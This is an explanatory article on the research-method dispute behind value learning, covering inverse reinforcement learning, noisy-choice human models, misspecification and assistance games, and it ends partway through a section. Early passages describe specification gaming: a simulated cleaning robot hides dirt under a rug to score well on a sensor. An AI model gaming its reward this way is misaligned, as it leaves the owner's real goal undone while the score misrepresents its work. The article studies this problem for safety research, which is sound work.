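# Theory First or Build and Refine: The Research-Method Dispute Behind Value Learning

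## Learning what people want, and two ways to research it

Value learning tries to have a machine infer what people want from evidence, such as their choices, demonstrations and corrections, instead of having a programmer write the goal by hand. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. From about 2015, researchers in that field argued over whether machines could safely learn human goals this way, and much of the argument was about how to do the research. Some took a theory-first approach and wanted an explanation of why a design should work, often in an idealised or worst-case setting, before anyone relied on it. Others took an iterative approach, building an approximate method, observing how it failed on real systems and repairing it.

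The dispute was first about inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a goal from observed behaviour) and assistance games, in which a machine helps a person and only the person knows the goal. It later extended to preference fine-tuning, often called RLHF, which adjusts a trained model using human judgements of which output is better.

### Why a hand-written goal goes wrong

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulates a house-cleaning robot on a floor of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, or it can pull a rug over it. The owner wants the dirt in the bin, but training favours a higher count from a cheap sensor that counts the squares that do not look dirty. After 500 practice runs, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor. It had used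 the rug twice and delivered no dirt to the bin, even though a small navigation bonus drew it toward the bin whenever it was carrying dirt.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already described the same trick as a thought experiment. An office robot rewarded for a room free of messes might cover the messes, or switch off its own vision so that it finds none.

The rule that turns the sensor reading into a score is a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number. A policy is the rule that determines what the machine does in each situation. Training searches for a policy that collects a high total reward over time, so the owner's purpose affects the search only to the extent that the reward function expresses it.

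A reward function sometimes expresses the designer's purpose perfectly well. In chess, a designer can write 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else (Van Roy, 2025, *Reward Learning*). Few household tasks are like that, and getting the numbers nearly right may not help. Van Roy gives an example with three states: an ordinary state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1, and a goal worth some large amount M, which the system can reach only through the stepping stone. After each visit to the goal, the system spends a very long time back in the ordinary state. Suppose the designer, knowing that the stepping stone leads somewhere good, credits it with M/20. The best policy under that reward function is to stay on the stepping stone forever. The system then collects M/20 a turn by the designer's numbers, but its true reward is −1 a turn, the worst result the example allows.

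The obvious fix is to penalize the trick. Osei penalized the robot for every use of the rug and for any dirt it was still carrying at the end. After 800 runs, it no longer used the rug and delivered two of the four patches. It had also learned from recorded runs of proper cleaning, so the result can't be attributed to the penalties alone. But Osei knew which tricks to penalize, and a real house allows more of them than anyone will list. This is the usual argument for having the robot infer the goal instead.

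### A model of how people choose

A robot can infer what a person wants from many kinds of evidence. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) count comparisons and demonstrations as evidence about the reward function a person has in mind. They also count pushing the robot away, switching it off, and a row of shoes that someone has lined up by the door.

None of this evidence means anything without a human model, the assumed link between what a person wants and what that person does or says. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a complete account of that link would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. So researchers simplify, and most of them simplify in the same way, with a noisy-choice rule:

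P(option) ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

In the model commonly called "Boltzmann rationality", the probability that a person picks an option grows exponentially with its value to that person. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that the choice is random at β = 0, and that as β goes to infinity the person always takes the best option.

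Suppose a householder finds some dirt. Putting it in the bin is worth 2 to her, and hiding it under the rug is worth 1. With β = 1, the weights are exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, so she uses the bin with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. With β = 3, the probability is about 95%.

The robot has to work in the opposite direction, inferring her values from her choice. Suppose it starts with two equally likely possibilities, that she values the bin 1 unit more than the rug or the rug 1 unit more than the bin. One day, in a hurry, she uses the rug by mistake. If the robot's human model has β = 1, this one choice raises the probability that she prefers the rug from 50% to 73%. If the model has β = 3, the probability rises to 95%. A model that overestimates how carefully people choose leads the robot to treat their mistakes as preferences. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality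 Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports more generally that setting β too high does particular harm to the inferred reward, and that estimating β from the data avoids much of that harm.

Both sides of the argument used the rule. Jeon and colleagues used it to model demonstrations, comparisons and even the off switch. Van Roy credits Paul Christiano and co-authors with popularising its two-option form in 2017 as a way to learn rewards from human comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still treats it as the standard model of human decisions in preference fine-tuning, usually with a single fixed β.

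### Misspecification and identifiability

Occasional slips matter less as observations accumulate, but other errors persist. Suppose the householder wants the dirt in the bin, but the bin is upstairs and her knee is bad, so she uses the rug every time. The robot's two possibilities do not include this one. With β = 1, ten such days put the odds in favour of "she prefers the rug" at about 22,000 to 1. This problem is called misspecification. The truth lies outside the set of possibilities the learner considers, so more data only make the learner more confident in something false.

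Real people provide many such cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring and the misjudging of small and large probabilities, all of which, unlike noise, push choices in a consistent direction. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the point formally for a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task's objective. The learned reward contains the same mistake, however many demonstrations it is learned from.

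A separate question is whether the reward function is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of a given kind would single it out, even assuming the human model is correct. In the two-option case, it is not. If the householder always uses the bin 73% of the time, the robot can work out only that β times the difference in value is 1. The difference could be 1 with β = 1, or ½ with β = 2. Adding 10 to both values would also leave the predicted choices unchanged.

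That ambiguity is mostly harmless, because doubling every value doesn't change which action is best. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a worse one. The paper gives each feature of a task its own β, which represents how much attention the demonstrator pays to that feature. When β is close to zero, any weight on the feature fits the demonstrations equally well. If someone never thinks about noise while vacuuming, their demonstrations give the robot no evidence of how much noise matters to them, and the robot may then vacuum at night. The paper proposes finding such gaps and asking the person for further demonstrations that cover them.

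How much this matters depends on what the inferred goal is used for. Skalse and Abate note that it need not be the true goal if the aim is only to copy a person's behaviour and the copying goes well, but it must be if the aim is to find out what the person wants. For that second use, they ask whether a slightly wrong human model gives a slightly wrong reward function or a badly wrong one. Misspecification may be manageable if the error in the reward function stays small, but if it does not, they think the problem may be insurmountable in practice.

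### Three groups

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was founded under another name in July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It worked mainly on the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre headquartered at the University of California, Berkeley, has aimed since 2016 for what CHAI (2022) calls "provably beneficial systems" over which people keep control. At OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, a group around Paul Christiano trained systems on comparisons made by people.

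All three saw the trouble with hand-written goals, but they disagreed about what to do next. When CHAI launched, Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots* quoted the centre's head, Stuart Russell, as saying that having designers specify a robot's values "would probably be a disaster".

### What "research taste" runs together

The dispute involves at least four separate questions, so taste, which researchers often use to explain differences of this sort, is too coarse an explanation. In *Research Taste*, an entry on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for the field), Arnold and patrickdward define taste as the intuition that guides researchers toward productive lines of inquiry.

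One question is whether theory or building comes first. *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015) argues that if you could not write a program even for an arbitrarily large computer, you are probably not ready to write a practical approximation of it. Chess met this condition in 1950, when Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching every line of play. Strong practical programs came decades later. The goal "Fill the universe with as much diamond as possible" does not meet it, since nobody knows how to write that program for a computer of any size. The essay concedes that trial and error with neural networks, guided by little theory, had already produced many useful applications.

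The dispute also concerns whether a finished method needs a guarantee or good measured performance. Osei's grid is a small example of the difference. Every patch of dirt that stops registering on the sensor has either reached the bin or incurred a fine, so the sensor's gain equals deliveries plus fines. If the designer stops the robot after K fined acts, deliveries can therefore never fall short of the sensor's gain by more than K, in any run. That is a guarantee, though only for this grid. The experiment used the softer fine, and its result of two deliveries out of four is a measurement. (Osei's numerical check of the identity seems to contain a slip, since both robots finish at 23 on the same floor, yet one supposedly gained two squares and the other three. The proof does not depend on this check.) CHAI includes proof in its mission statement. Preference fine-tuning developed around measured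 performance. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, describes its practitioners as doing "empirical alignment", which aims at performance on specific skills and does not measure how well a model matches specific values.

What counts as evidence is a separate question from what standard a method must meet, though the two are easy to confuse. Skalse and Abate prove theorems, without using a robot, about how far a person can depart from a human model before inferences based on that model fail. A researcher who wants a guarantee might still distrust such results because real systems won't satisfy the assumptions. Another might ask only for good measured performance, yet change plans because of a thought experiment about a rug.

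The last question is whether early failures will be visible and repairable. MIRI's essay cites a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell had a genetic algorithm design an oscillating circuit. One solution left out the capacitors and used the circuit board's tracks as a radio, which picked up a signal from a nearby computer. If they had tested it on a simulated board with no radio waves, they would have seen nothing wrong. MIRI concluded that for smarter-than-human systems extensive testing is "essential, but not sufficient". The case also supports building and refining, since a trial on real hardware exposed the trick.

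Osei's work includes a small example of repair. In an early version, training overwrote the recorded runs of honest cleaning, and deliveries slid back toward their starting level. Storing the recordings separately fixed the problem. But Osei could detect the failure by counting deliveries, whereas value learning assumes that nobody has written down the true score. Researchers' taste in methods can't settle whether people would notice a comparable failure in a much more capable system, because that depends on how the machines and their overseers would behave.

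People can combine these answers in different ways. Someone can build first, trust experiments over idealised analysis, expect most failures to be visible, and still refuse to rely on a powerful system without a guarantee. Someone else can start with theory because it requires few resources, and accept a method that works well but has no guarantee. Organisations also mixed their answers. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* sets out a basic-theory agenda on "high reliability" and a machine-learning agenda on "error tolerance". In a reply to a critic under *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, one researcher, apparently its author, described the default in machine learning as 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and argued for something closer to half and half.

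This history leaves two questions. Was the dispute over value learning really about research method, or did people with compatible methods disagree about what machines would do and how well anyone could model a human being? Companies went on to use preference fine-tuning widely, with successes and some well-documented failures. What does that record imply for the theory-first and iterative approaches?

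## Inferring goals from behaviour, 2000–2019

In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which the householder's robot faces. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) with two uses in mind. A machine could learn a skill by watching someone who has it, or a scientist could find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Later methods were much better at the first than the second, and the critics in AI alignment cared mostly about the second.

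### The rewards that fit

Ng and Russell began with an observer who knows how the environment works and sees a complete, optimal policy. To keep the notation short, call whatever action the policy takes in each state a₁. The value of a state is the reward there plus the value of what comes next, multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. In matrix form:

V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

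Here R lists the reward of each state, P₁ holds the probabilities of moving between states under a₁, and I is the identity matrix. The action a₁ is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states, a step that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in lecture slides. Substituting for V turns this into a condition on the rewards, which an explainer in an online AI magazine, The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, gives as:

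(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

The observer knows everything in this inequality except R.

In a simple example, a room is either tidy or messy. Cleaning makes it tidy at the next step, and leaving it alone makes it messy, whatever its current state. The householder always cleans, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A tidy room stays tidy, so its value is R(tidy) / (1 − 0.9), or 10 R(tidy). A messy room gives R(messy) once and is tidy from then on, so its value is R(messy) + 9 R(tidy). Cleaning is optimal if the tidy room's value is at least as large as the messy room's, which reduces to R(tidy) ≥ R(messy).

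Rewards of 1 for tidy and 0 for messy satisfy the inequality, as do 100 and 99.9, or 0 and 0. The all-zero reward satisfies it in every problem, because any matrix multiplied by a list of zeros gives zeros. With that reward, every outcome is equally good, so any behaviour is optimal.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and used heuristics to deal with it. Among the reward functions that fit, they looked for the one that makes the observed action beat the next-best action by the widest total margin, with a cap on the size of the rewards. They also subtracted a penalty, λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which favours reward functions that are zero in most states. The resulting problem can be solved efficiently by linear programming.

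In the room, the total margin over the two states is 1.8 × (R(tidy) − R(messy)). With rewards capped at 1 and λ below 1.8, the method returns 1 for tidy and −1 for messy. With λ above 1.8, the penalty outweighs the margin and it returns all zeros again. Neither answer has much to do with how strongly the householder feels, because someone who barely prefers a tidy room cleans exactly as often as someone who can't stand a mess, and the method gives the same answer for both. This matters when the robot has to weigh tidiness against something else, such as the risk of waking a baby.

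Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, repeat Russell's early point that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Their solution requires a person whose choices are noisy, because how often someone picks the worse option indicates how much worse it is. They recover the reward, up to a constant, by observing behaviour in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. Noisy versions of inverse reinforcement learning became the norm. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) call the version in their title the most popular formulation.

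### Matching the expert without finding the goal

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an apprentice does not need the true reward. Their main example was highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, distance from the kerb, speed, choice of lane and many other factors. They could drive competently but didn't believe they could write down the weight of each factor. In their experience, engineers adjusted a hand-written reward until the behaviour looked right.

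They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). The features φ(s) are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a state, such as whether the car is in the middle lane. The weights w are unknown, and their absolute values add up to at most 1. For any policy π, one can total each feature over time, with the usual discount, and average over many runs. Abbeel and Ng call this list of totals the policy's feature expectations, μ(π). Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the policy's expected total reward is the same weighted sum of these totals:

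value of π = w·μ(π)

Now suppose the apprentice's totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's totals, μ_E. Then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

This holds for every permitted w, so the apprentice performs within ε of the expert under the expert's own reward, whatever that reward is.

The algorithm closes the distance in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
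2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights by ordinary reinforcement learning, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

When the loop stops, at least one policy on the list does as well as the expert to within ε. The designer can look through the policies and choose one, or a computer can mix several by picking one at random at the start of each run, so that the average totals come close to the expert's. The weights from step 2 are guesses at the reward, but the algorithm uses them only to find where the apprentice still falls short. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm need not recover the true reward.

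They proved that the loop always stops after a limited number of rounds, and they gave a number of demonstrations that is enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ:

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × log(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features. Suppose there are 15 features, γ is 0.9, and the designer wants 95% confidence of coming within 1 unit of the expert, on a scale where no policy can earn more than 10. The formula then asks for about 19,000 demonstrations. This is a worst-case figure, and their experiments needed far less. In a driving simulator with 15 features, each style of driving took one demonstration lasting two minutes.

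In Abbeel and Ng's experiment, one of them demonstrated five driving styles, some of them bad. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds, a person inspected the apprentice's policies and chose the final one for each style. The apprentice broadly copied all five styles. Its collision total in the nasty style was 0.133, compared with the demonstrator's 0.117. Abbeel and Ng could not score the results by the true reward because nobody had written one down.

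The learned weights mostly made sense, but in the fifth style the algorithm gave collisions a slightly positive weight, 0.009, against 0.81 for the middle lane. The driver in that style had kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, and so crashed into the ones in that lane. The positive weight hardly matters in the simulator, but a driver who mildly enjoys crashes might behave quite differently in another car park or another city from one who doesn't care about them.

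The householder's robot can run into the same trouble. Give it two features, "the floor is clean" and "the dirt is in the bin". Her old house has no rug, so the two always go together, and with γ = 0.9 her total for each is 10. Her behaviour has a value of 10 whether the reward counts only the clean floor, counts only the bin, or splits the weight evenly between them. A robot that matches her totals does well under all three rewards, as the theorem guarantees. If the algorithm starts from a policy of doing nothing, it gives the features equal weight, because the gap between her totals and the robot's is the same for both.

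Then she moves to a house with a rug, where the bin is far away. Suppose that hiding dirt under the rug earns totals of 10 for the clean floor and 0 for the bin, while carrying it to the bin earns 4 for each. With the weight split evenly, the rug scores 5 and the bin scores 4, so the robot uses the rug. If she cared all along about getting the dirt into the bin, she gets 0 when the robot could have earned her 4. The theorem still holds, because it applied only to the old house.

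The guarantee Abbeel and Ng proved is an excellent result for someone who wants a helper in a familiar setting. Their method needs few demonstrations, and if the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, performance falls only in proportion to the gap. A designer who finds that the robot hides dirt in the new house can record a few more demonstrations there. The result is of little use to someone who needs the machine to act on the right goal in places where nobody has demonstrated anything. These two people disagree about what a guarantee has to cover, not about whether to want a proof.

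### What unlimited data would leave unsolved

In 2015, Christiano set out the main objection to using this approach for AI safety. He was sympathetic to the programme because he thought researchers could start experiments at once and would have a fairly clear warning if their ability to control AI fell behind their ability to build it. But he worried about its underlying assumption that one can treat a person as an imperfect rational agent and extract the values they are imperfectly pursuing.

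To isolate this assumption, he removed every other difficulty by supposing an unlimited computer and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The remaining task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" and considered it wide open.

The difficulty comes from wanting the machine to outperform people. Machine learning normally treats a more accurate model as a better one. But a perfectly accurate model of the householder includes the days when she is in a hurry or her knee hurts, and a robot that follows it will do exactly what she would have done. To do better, the robot has to identify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes and leave them out. Christiano wrote, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Accuracy can't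 be used to identify the mistakes, because the lookup table is equally accurate whichever parts of her behaviour are classed as mistakes.

He doubted that anyone would write such a model down soon. People are not rational agents with noise added, and describing all their departures from rationality might be as hard as describing all human behaviour. Cognitive scientists might even find that the question has no well-defined answer. He noted that asking what the brain optimises would most likely lead to something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone meant by human values.

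None of this counts against apprenticeship. Christiano accepted that simple error models had been good enough in narrow domains where people act roughly rationally, and gave driving from one place to another as an example. By 2008, researchers were using inverse reinforcement learning to infer route preferences from drivers' GPS records, with about 20 features and a road network of hundreds of thousands of states. Christiano doubted that the approach would work for designing a city or running a company.

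His argument shows that a problem is open, not that nobody can solve it. It is also hard to place in either camp. The argument is theoretical and concerns an idealised case, but he wanted experiments to go ahead and recommended more theory partly to find other practical approaches.

Steinhardt and Evans raised a less idealised set of worries, pointing out that a model of a person can be wrong about more than biases. A student who studies every night to pass a test is doing something unpleasant for a distant reward. A machine with only a few evenings of data may conclude that the student likes studying. The machine may also misjudge what a person knows. If the householder has never noticed the bin in the cellar, a robot that assumes she knows about it will conclude from her use of the rug that she prefers it to the bin.

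Steinhardt had argued earlier that machine learning is good at predicting observed signals but less good at inferring the unobserved quantities in a model. A reward function is one such quantity, so a model can predict the student's evenings very well and still be wrong about what the student wants. Testing its predictions on more evenings of the same kind may not reveal the error.

Rohin Shah, who edited the series in which the Alignment Forum republished both posts, noted that some of these worries would disappear if one had a person's entire policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. Short records of behaviour are a practical problem of this sort that better data would fix, but Christiano's problem would remain even with complete data.

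### Goals and irrationality together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised a version of Christiano's worry. They modelled a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. As in Christiano's thought experiment, the machine is given the whole policy, so further observation would add no information.

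Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof is one line, since a planner can ignore its input and always produce π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose the householder puts dirt in the bin every time. Three quite different people would do the same:

| Planner | Reward for bin | Reward for rug | Predicted choice | What a robot maximising that reward does |
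|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the best option | 1 | 0 | Bin | Uses the bin |
| Anti-rational: takes the worst option | −1 | 0 | Bin | Uses the rug |
| Indifferent: uses the bin regardless | 0 | 0 | Bin | Either |

All three explanations predict the behaviour perfectly, however long the robot watches, but the first two imply that it should do opposite things.

Armstrong and Mindermann also borrowed a bound on how badly this can turn out. Regret is the gap between the highest achievable total reward and the total the machine receives. If a machine has no information about the reward function, then for any policy it follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a single choice between bin and rug, the largest possible regret is 2. A robot that always uses the bin has a regret of 2 if the true rewards are −1 for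 the bin and 1 for the rug. A robot that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1 in the worst case, which is half the maximum. Because the bound takes the worst case over every conceivable reward function, including ones no human has ever had, it does not predict how a real household robot would perform.

The paper's more surprising result is that the robot can't solve this problem by preferring simple explanations, although that preference usually weakens impossibility results of this kind. Simplicity doesn't rule out even the anti-rational householder in the table, whom most people find absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any compatible pair can regenerate the observed policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs in the table come close to that minimum because each adds only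 a few lines to a program for her behaviour, such as "give 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, then pick the highest".

They proved two results about this, for any programming language that can express a handful of basic operations briefly:

- The three degenerate pairs are among the simplest explanations of any policy, to within a small constant.
- For any pair (p, R) that fits, the pair with both signs reversed, (−p, −R), fits equally well and is about equally complex.

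The second result is more damaging. Even if the robot somehow arrived at a sensible account of the householder, an account in which she wants the exact opposite and always acts against her own wishes would be about as simple, because reversing a sign twice adds almost no complexity.

They argued only informally that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones, so this remains a conjecture. A reasonable account of a person has to include the size of each bias as well as its existence. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to get such details right for each individual. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and within them, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.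 So an account of someone's irrationality contains many choices that their behaviour doesn't settle. The conjecture seems plausible, but nobody can prove much about it because the definition of "reasonable" rests on human judgement.

The theorem still allows value learning. People constantly infer each other's goals, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann took this to mean that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational and which goals are likely. They called these "normative assumptions", since observation alone can't supply them, and hoped that a few would be enough to infer the rest from data. The noisy-choice rule already contains one, that β is positive. This means people tend to pick what they value more, which rules out the anti-rational householder. Nobody seriously objects to that assumption, but researchers disagree about whether the others a machine needs,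 about memory, impatience, false beliefs and so on, are few and roughly right.

Examining how a person's brain reaches decisions might replace some of them. In the paper's appendix, Alice, a poker player, calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want the money, or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and her action fits both explanations. If one could read the procedure in her head and saw that it estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when that chance was high, the first explanation would seem much more plausible. But one would have to know what the parts of the procedure mean, and labelling the parts of a brain is also a hard problem.

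### How wrong a human model can be

Several researchers tried to supply better assumptions. By 2015, Evans and co-authors had inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and a form of impatience that leads people to reverse their earlier choices. This works if the researcher has guessed the right kind of bias. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues modelled people as planning a little, acting, and then planning again, which allowed their program to infer goals from failed attempts. If the householder carries dirt halfway upstairs, finds the door locked and turns back, it is hard to explain why she set out using a model that assumes perfect planning, but a program that allows for limited planning can still infer that she was heading for the bin.

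In 2019, Shah and three co-authors, including Pieter Abbeel, asked whether a machine could learn a demonstrator's biases from data rather than guess them. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning and tested it on simulated demonstrators with systematic biases. The network still needed a starting point, which was either a set of tasks with known rewards or the assumption that the demonstrator was close to rational. Armstrong and Mindermann, who saw an early version of the work, called it a promising first try. The work doesn't contradict their theorem, because both starting points are normative assumptions.

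Learning the planner could give better rewards than relying on a wrong assumption about the bias. But the network only approximated a planner, and the approximation lost more accuracy than the learning gained. These results apply to particular tasks and the neural planners of 2019, and better planners might change the balance. Still, they suggest that "let the data decide" was not a ready answer to Christiano.

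In 2022, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied how much a small error in the human model distorts the inferred reward, with mixed results. In the worst case, a tiny error in the model, chosen to do the most damage, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

This can happen under the noisy-choice rule. With β = 1, a householder who uses the rug one time in a thousand must value the bin 6.9 units more than the rug. If she uses the rug one time in a million, the difference is 13.8 units. Her behaviour in the two cases differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet the inferred difference in value doubles, and it grows without limit as the slips become rarer.

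Their favourable result needs further assumptions, roughly that one set of reward parameters clearly fits the data best and that the fit gets steadily worse further from it. The error in the reward then grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so work on better models is worthwhile. They tested this on control tasks with simulated and human data, and considered it the more important of their two findings.

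*Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) stated exactly which departures from each standard human model still lead to an acceptable reward function. "Acceptable" can mean, for example, that the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly, or at least that it identifies the right best policy. These are worst-case results, since a departure counts as tolerable only if the inferred reward is acceptable for every reward function the person might have. They also assume unlimited data.

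The model of a perfectly rational person tolerates almost no departure from its assumptions. The noisy-choice model is more robust and can work even when β is wrong. Suppose the householder chooses with β = 1 and the robot assumes 3. After unlimited observation, the robot infers a difference in value between the options that is one third of the true size but has the right sign, so it still picks the right option. This is consistent with the earlier finding that overestimating β does harm, because that harm comes from reading too much into a limited number of choices.

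All of the standard models can infer the wrong values if they assume the wrong discount factor. Suppose the householder values dirt in the bin at 2 and dirt under the rug at 1, but the trip to the bin takes five minutes and she discounts by 0.8 a minute. The bin is then worth 2 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.66, when she decides, so she uses the rug. A robot that assumes a discount of 0.9 concludes that she values dirt in the bin at no more than 1 / 0.9⁵, or about 1.69. If the robot had to choose for her, with no delay, between dirt in the bin and something she values at 1.8, it would wrongly choose the second.

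Skalse and Abate later measured the size of such errors and found that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and her co-authors had proved something similar but had drawn a more hopeful lesson from their other theorem. The findings are compatible because Skalse and Abate studied what could go wrong across all the people and environments the mathematics allows, while Hong's group also studied when a better human model reliably gives a better reward. Which result should guide a designer depends partly on how much damage one bad inference could do, and partly on whether real people depart from the model in harmless or damaging ways, a question that only studies of people can settle.

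## Assistance games, from the 2016 definition to a system tested with people in 2025

In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot only watches while the householder cleans as she normally would. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws in this. One is that the robot would adopt her reward function as its own. If she makes coffee every morning, the robot should learn to bring her coffee, not to get some for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising her reward, whatever that turns out to be.

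The other flaw is that doing a task efficiently is often a poor way to teach it. Someone who wants a robot to make coffee would explain the steps, show it where the spare supplies are, let it try, and put up with some bad coffee. None of this fits a method that assumes people act as if the robot weren't there. Two of the paper's four authors, Russell and Abbeel, had helped invent the methods it criticises.

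### The game

Their alternative was a game for two players, a human and a robot. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and most researchers now call it an assistance game. It has these components:

- S, the possible states of the world, such as where the dirt is and where each player stands.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
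- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. One member of it, θ, describes what this particular human wants.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ.
- P₀, the probability distribution that supplies the starting state and θ. Both players know it.
- γ, the discount factor.

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn at random from P₀, and only the human sees θ. At every step both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The robot's policy can depend on the states and actions it has observed, but not on θ. Because the reward is shared, both players gain when the robot finds out what the human wants, so nobody has to program teaching or learning into them. In *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) listed several properties of optimal solutions, the first of which was an incentive for the robot to ask questions.

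Planning for two players who must each anticipate the other is extremely hard in general, and known algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially. An assistance game is easier because θ is the only information the players don't share. This means the game can be treated as a problem for a single coordinator, who sees everything both players see except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "walk to the bin if you want the dirt in the bin, and wait if you prefer the rug". The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden and the planner tracks the probabilities of its possible values.

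Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for any pair of policies in the game, some policy for the coordinator earns the same total reward. The coordinator's problem has only |S| × |Θ| hidden states. It also follows that the robot can discard the history and keep just the current state and its probabilities over θ. But the result describes the best the two players could do if they agreed on a plan before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a person to carry out her half of the plan.

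### When a good demonstration is a poor lesson

In the paper's small example, the human can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

Suppose the robot assumes that she simply makes whatever is worth most to her. If she makes two staples, it concludes that θ is below ½. The remaining values of θ average ¼, so 90 staples are worth 67.5 on average, against 50 for the mixed batch. The robot therefore makes staples. If she makes one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly ½ and makes 50 of each.

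Her true θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

Making one of each gives her 0.02 less now and 4.1 more later. Her choice slightly misleads the robot, which concludes that she is indifferent between the two items, but the robot then makes the batch that is best for her. She does better by making one of each whenever 51 is more than both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, which means θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The robot's responses are still best after she switches to this rule, so neither player has a reason to change.

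This example proves only that such games exist, but the feature behind the result is common. The robot will do far more of the work than the person, so a small sacrifice during training is worth making. Designers should therefore expect experienced users to break the assumption that they are giving expert demonstrations.

An experiment tested this on a larger problem, with simulated people. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each game, and in the second half the robot started from a random square and acted alone. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features of the squares. An expert demonstrator headed for the best square and stayed there. An instructive one chose the path τ that maximised

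φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward collected along the path. The second penalises any gap between the path's feature totals, φ(τ), and the totals the robot would expect from someone with that θ, φ_θ. The parameter η sets the balance between the two terms. In one illustrated case, the instructive path visited both areas of high reward, so the robot learned about both.

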